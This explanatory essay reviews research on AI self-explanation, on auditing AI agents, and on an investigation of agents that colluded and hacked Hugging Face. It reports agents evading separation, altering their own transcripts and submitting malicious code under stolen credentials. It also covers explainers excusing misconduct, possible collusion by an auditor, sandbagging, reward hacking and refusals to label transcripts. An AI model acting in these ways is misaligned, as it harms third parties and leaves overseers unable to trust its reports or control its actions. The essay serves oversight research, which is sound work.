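Training helped in every row, though not always enough to be useful. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, so its answers were uninformative. After training, it outperformed Opus on moral judgments. The larger model answered no too often, and even after training it missed 89 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its moral judgment.

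Developers usually want an explanation rather than a yes or no, and the results for explanations were worse. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full reports on the causes of their behavior. On the hint task, the larger model's accuracy at citing the hint only when it was responsible rose from 59 to 68 percent, slightly above Opus at 64 percent. Qwen3-8B did not improve. Opus attributed every moral judgment to the user's opinion, an explanation that always sounds plausible but was right only half the time.

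The researchers then gave the trained models' reports to five observers of different abilities, who had to predict the effects of edits. The reports helped the weakest observers and made the strongest ones less accurate. A strong observer, such as Opus 4.8, already predicts well from the transcript alone, and the reports contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which gave it reasons to abandon correct predictions. Testing explanations by prediction can therefore mislead, since a developer who used only a weak observer would have concluded that the training worked.

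Skill on a narrow task is particularly poor evidence of general skill. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Their own yes-or-no training transferred better from real conversations to hints. But researchers could check the answers in both settings, so this result doesn't show that the skill extends to questions whose answers nobody can check.

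### Does a model know itself best?

If models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, a trained self-explainer might be right where other explainers fail. To test for such knowledge, researchers usually train two models on the same facts about one of them and compare their predictions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) had models predict simple properties of their own short replies, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) had models predict what would happen if someone removed a hint or replaced some of the target model's activations.

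| What the models predicted | Target model | Target predicting itself | Another model predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of short replies | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| The effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| The effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

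The target model has a large advantage in three rows and none in the other. CHIVE also found no advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the pair that Li and colleagues used, on 23,944 examples about each target. The outsider predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did, whichever model was the target. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile. It may also appear only after a model has learned how the target generally behaves, which takes more data when the behaviors are diverse.

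*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as one being better suited to the task. Binder and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the advantage also holds when the models swap roles, with GPT-4o predicting itself better than Llama did. But another model can still be at a disadvantage because it processes text differently from the target. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the older Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as that model did itself, and both beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The advantage there seems to extend to any model with similar activations. A close relative of the target might therefore make a good explainer, though it would probably share more of the target's mistakes.

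To avoid comparing two models, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how a cue affected its own answers, using its original behavior as the answer key. They also penalized it for changing that behavior, but it changed somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals. A model that had only memorized the answer key would have kept describing its old behavior. Replacing activations also tended to shift the model's answers and explanations together, so the two seem to share some computation. The effect disappeared without the penalty, and each model learned only one narrow task.

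The clearest positive results come from tasks with very short answers. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model asked about a property of its own reply works out the reply internally, then identifies the property. This would explain why their models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, and perhaps why the advantage disappeared on CHIVE's long responses. It doesn't explain the negative result on hints and follow-up questions, where the answers were also short.

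For ordinary explanations, self-knowledge so far seems to add little. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations improved prediction by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the replacements, but the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the improvement. Li and colleagues found some of the largest advantages from self-knowledge, but they say developers must still confirm self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A model's own goals may also affect how it explains itself.

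### Practice cases and real ones

A high score on CHIVE's questions has no direct use, because anyone who can run the target model could make the edits instead. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for harder cases, where nobody can check the explanation. Both involve explaining why a model did something unusual, but in CHIVE an edit reveals the answer. A tool that did well on CHIVE might therefore deserve more trust in the harder cases.

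One can object that the hard cases differ in kind from those in CHIVE's evaluation. Any cause the evaluation can detect is something in the prompt that a person can name and change. The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, which is sensible for a test but makes it less like the cases that worry developers. For example, a model forms a suspicion of being tested from many cues at once. A tool could be good at detecting that suspicion and still fail to notice that a parameter's name caused an arithmetic error. Poor results on CHIVE would then understate the tool's ability on the hard cases.

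Karvonen and colleagues accept that the proxy is only as good as its overlap with real uses, but they point out that many of their edits work by changing how the model interprets its input. For example, Gemma invented a charity because of how it interpreted a headline. This reply is somewhat convincing because "this is a test" is also an interpretation of a prompt, but it applies much less to a renamed parameter. Researchers could measure how much the difference matters by scoring tools separately on the behaviors that depend on an interpretation. If the tools helped only on those behaviors, the objection would be largely right.

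Developers may also be able to make some hard cases easier by using several rewrites, since no single rewrite removes the model's suspicion cleanly but each can have different side effects. One might add realistic clutter, another might change the setting, and a third might lower the stakes. If the behavior changes whenever the suspicion falls, and stays the same under rewrites that don't affect the suspicion, the side effects become an unlikely explanation. But someone still has to measure the suspicion each time, and when the model never mentions it, they have to use the same kind of tool whose reliability is in question.

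## When the explaining model errs or misleads

Investigators have already had to rely on an explaining model whose work they could only partly check. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

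### How the investigators used AI

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels. Wijk and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI supplied free. Sol was itself under investigation. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an OpenAI research model that the company did not intend for production.

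Sol searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people. It read each transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behavior, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another explainer then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote a report. The explainers produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read parts of the transcripts themselves, but usually parts an explainer had picked out.

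To find out why agents joined the attack, explainers tagged the reasons that 100 agents expressed during the busiest hour for joining. According to the tags, 97 hoped to learn about the program that scored the test, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the tags closely.

The tags also cover only what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may leave out real causes. For example, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues think this pushed them toward cheating. Running the same agents on solvable tasks would test this, but the investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the transcripts, so their explainers could read the transcripts but couldn't experiment on that model.

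### Where the explainers went wrong

Some of the mistakes were simple. One explainer left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up but also found some real conflicts between agents.

One check gives a rough idea of how much the explainers missed. Early on, the investigators had an explainer try to trace 100 random messages to their authors using the 285 or so transcripts they had. It traced three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six, so the explainer had missed at least half of those it could have traced, though the numbers are very small. Later, with a nearly complete set of transcripts and instructions to keep trying,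 an explainer found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

The explainers also missed important facts. In a post on X, Greenblatt writes that the investigators learned some of what they now consider key only on their third visit. For example, Wijk and colleagues had thought an important agent's name referred to a stage in a project. They had also searched for deception without noticing that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. When they searched for this specifically, they found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts. Both the fuller data and the more precise question helped.

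Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The explainer that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. According to Albergotti, a second explainer suggested that the first might even have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

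A charitable reading can be right. When another agent chose a method because it seemed "less suspicious", an explainer argued that the agent was worried about an automated filter, not a person, and that may well be true. But if explainers usually favor the innocent reading, a reviewer can't tell from their conclusion alone whether the evidence supports it.

Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they would have understood far less without AI, because no human team could have read so much in six days.

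### Justifying wrong actions

An explainer that adopts an agent's viewpoint may defend the agent's mistakes. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this with a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation. A language model explained each action in one sentence. The researchers gave each of three explainers 20 wrong actions. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the opposite way and the program's own planner had rated an action in that direction as better.

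GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong actions, and Gemini justified 19. Their explanations cited correct numbers but presented the mistakes as sensible caution about costs, smoothing out demand, or following the forecast. The samples are too small to show that any of the three is worse. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

The prompt encouraged justification. It asked why the program had chosen the action, presented the action as a deliberate choice, and told the explainer to ignore "the math". Arguably, then, the explainers did what they were told. Raval and colleagues reply that real deployments use prompts like this, but they didn't test a neutral one. They also didn't record how they selected the 20 cases.

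The explainers also had no direct way of knowing that the actions were wrong. They saw the latest reading, the forecast and the program's estimate of demand, but not the next change in demand or the planner's ratings. Some of their justifications may even have been true explanations. If the program raised generation because the forecast rose, saying so is correct even if raising generation was a mistake. The result shows that these explainers seldom objected when a question assumed that an action was sensible, but not how often they were wrong about the action's cause.

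### Favoring models from the same developer

Sol's leniency toward the OpenAI agents could be favoritism toward its own family of models, or it could come from reading thousands of lines of the agents' reasoning and adopting their viewpoint. In the second case, Sol might have been just as lenient toward another developer's agents. The investigation can't distinguish between these explanations because both Sol and the agents came from OpenAI.

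There is evidence that judge models share preferences when they rank ideas, but ranking ideas is a different task from reporting misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ask whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. They treat this as an open question and say they are beginning to work on it.

Answering it takes at least two auditors and agents from two developers, A and B. Suppose A's auditor misses 30 percent of the misconduct by A's agents and 20 percent of the misconduct by B's. This looks like favoritism, but A's agents may simply be harder to catch. B's auditor provides the comparison. If m(X, Y) is the share of misconduct by Y's agents that X's auditor misses, then

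combined favoritism = [m(A, A) − m(A, B)] − [m(B, A) − m(B, B)]

If B's auditor also misses 30 percent of the misconduct by A's agents and 20 percent of the misconduct by B's, the result is zero, and A's agents are probably just harder to catch. If it misses 20 percent for A's agents and 30 percent for B's, the result is 20 points, the sum of the two auditors' favoritism. People have to label the misconduct before using this measure, because otherwise nobody knows what the auditors missed.

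### False alarms

An auditor that flags more transcripts can catch more misconduct, but it will also flag more innocent agents. Hall and Thompson measured this trade-off on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labeled. They tested five auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they allowed the auditors to flag 5 percent of the innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, which is doing badly on purpose to hide one's abilities. Most of the sandbagging cases are artificial, since researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning.

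A 5 percent false-alarm rate is high when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates will flag 80 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 transcripts without it, so only 14 percent of its flags will be correct. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem at a smaller scale. Sol searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a human and found ten hits, only three to six of which were real. The false-alarm rate was under 1 percent, but 40 to 70 percent of the hits were false.

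Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but that they are very useful for estimating how common a behavior is. The estimate can correct for known error rates:

share of transcripts with misconduct = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 percent of the transcripts, and the formula gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1 percent, which is correct. But the error rates must also hold for the new transcripts. If the false-alarm rate there is 6 percent, the same calculation gives about 2.3 percent, more than twice the true share. The method therefore works better for common behaviors than for rare ones.

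Training can also teach an auditor to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to find behaviors they had planted through a target model's standing instructions. They first tried two simple rewards, one for transcripts that looked concerning and one for finding the planted behavior. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

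Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing planted in them, which made up half of the training cases in their best version. Without these, training gave the auditor little reason to report that it found nothing, and it raised too many false alarms. The trained Haiku model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it seldom flagged a harmless target.

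### Telling error, bias and intent apart

A false explanation looks the same whether the explainer made a mistake, was biased, or meant to mislead. Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that Sol meant to mislead. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

The investigators had some reason to worry about sabotage. Sol was one of the models under investigation and had cooperated with other agents on things it knew were unwanted. Reading about this may have made it more likely to think of colluding with them. In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) detected cheating on software tasks at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. But cheating to get a better score is different from misreporting what other agents did, and Greenblatt writes that the investigators had no strong reason to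 expect sabotage. Researchers have shown that language models can give misleading labels to features.

The three causes should leave different evidence. Careless errors should vary when several explainers repeat the analysis, and some should make the agents look worse than they were. One explainer left data out of a figure, and another invented differences between datasets. Both errors are consistent with carelessness, since neither clearly helped anyone.

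A bias produces errors that mostly point in one direction, and those errors should change when the material is presented differently. For example, investigators could give new explainers the same case with "the board" replaced by "the other agents in the test". If the new explainers stopped treating the approval as an excuse, the original wording probably misled the first explainer. If they still made excuses, investigators could replace the AI agent with a human hacker who did the same things. Harsher judgments of the human would suggest a bias in favor of AI agents.

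A consistent lean could come from bias or deliberate distortion, so it does not establish intent. Stronger evidence would be if the explainer answered correctly when little depended on the answer, but wrongly when the correct answer would expose another model. Investigators could ask Sol, without mentioning the attack, whether approval from an unauthorized message board counts as permission. If Sol says no but accepts that excuse in its report, the error did not come from a lack of knowledge. It could still come from bias, so investigators should also test whether Sol stops accepting the excuse when it expects people to check its work. An honest explainer might also take more care when it expects to be checked, but its accuracy should then improve on all kinds of findings, not only those that would expose other models.

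An explainer's reasoning or activations might also show a plan to mislead, which would be stronger evidence of intent than any pattern of errors. Finding no such plan would be much weaker evidence against intent, since a capable model might avoid writing it down, and the tools that read activations are unreliable. "Intent" is also an awkward word for what Rosu and Wang observed. Their auditor's false alarms were systematic and served to earn a reward, but this doesn't show that it had any aim beyond the habits that training had rewarded.

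### Safeguards and their limits

Using an explainer from another developer should reduce the risk of favoritism and of collusion between copies of one model. It helps less with ordinary errors, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The other developer's model may also refuse to help. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label transcripts for Hall and Thompson, who kept METR's original prompt and suspect that a different one would have worked. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, commercial models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

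Researchers can measure how often an explainer errs by testing it on cases with known answers. Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on three models that it had trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly, which would happen about 3 percent of the time by random guessing. However, the saboteurs were overt, and a model that hid its aims would be harder to catch.

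High scores on planted errors may not carry over to a large investigation. A second work titled *Verifying the Verifiers*, by the economists Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott, measures how well models find errors in policy research papers. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent of the errors in a set of papers with one error each. Sol is apparently the same model that made so many mistakes with the Hugging Face transcripts. Finding one error in a paper is much easier than working out what hundreds of agents did over several days. The 99 percent figure also doesn't cover false alarms, which the researchers measured with an earlier model.

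Wijk and colleagues could check part of their analysis against known answers. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so an explainer helped write a program to estimate it. They tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but one was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of the program's accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few of them. Investigators could check judgments about deception in a similar way, by inserting invented deceptive passages into some transcripts and counting how many the explainer reports. But an explainer that recognized the test could report all of these passages and still hide real ones.

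Requiring quoted evidence makes some claims much easier to check. Greenblatt and his colleagues asked their explainers to set out each argument with its evidence so that a person could follow it. If the claim is that an agent knew it was breaking the rules, a reviewer can look up the quoted passage. But many quotes made no sense without a lot of the surrounding text, so checking even one could take a while. Readers of the published report have less evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotes from the agents' reasoning and the rest are paraphrases.

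Sol reported that the agents very rarely tried to hide their actions from people, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. Quotations can't show that there were no other attempts, so this finding depends on Sol having noticed and reported any that occurred. If Sol favors the agents, its reports of misconduct are more believable than its reports of finding none.

Quotes from an agent's reasoning are useful only if the reasoning is visible and reflects what the agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An explaining model may then have no passage to quote, even when its explanation is right.

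Neutral questions are the easiest safeguard to add. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the explainer whether the program's action was justified and telling it to object if not. They also suggest having it compare the action with the next-best alternative. They tested neither idea. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, but many errors remained.

A question can also bias an explainer in the other direction, since an explainer asked to find deception may see it in an ordinary message. To check for this, investigators could ask one explainer for evidence that an agent knew it lacked permission and another for evidence that it thought it had permission. If both return equally confident reports from the same passage, the passage doesn't show which is true. Neutral wording can't remove bias that comes from the transcript. The agents called their message board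 "the board", and an explainer that reads enough of their messages may start to use the word as they did.
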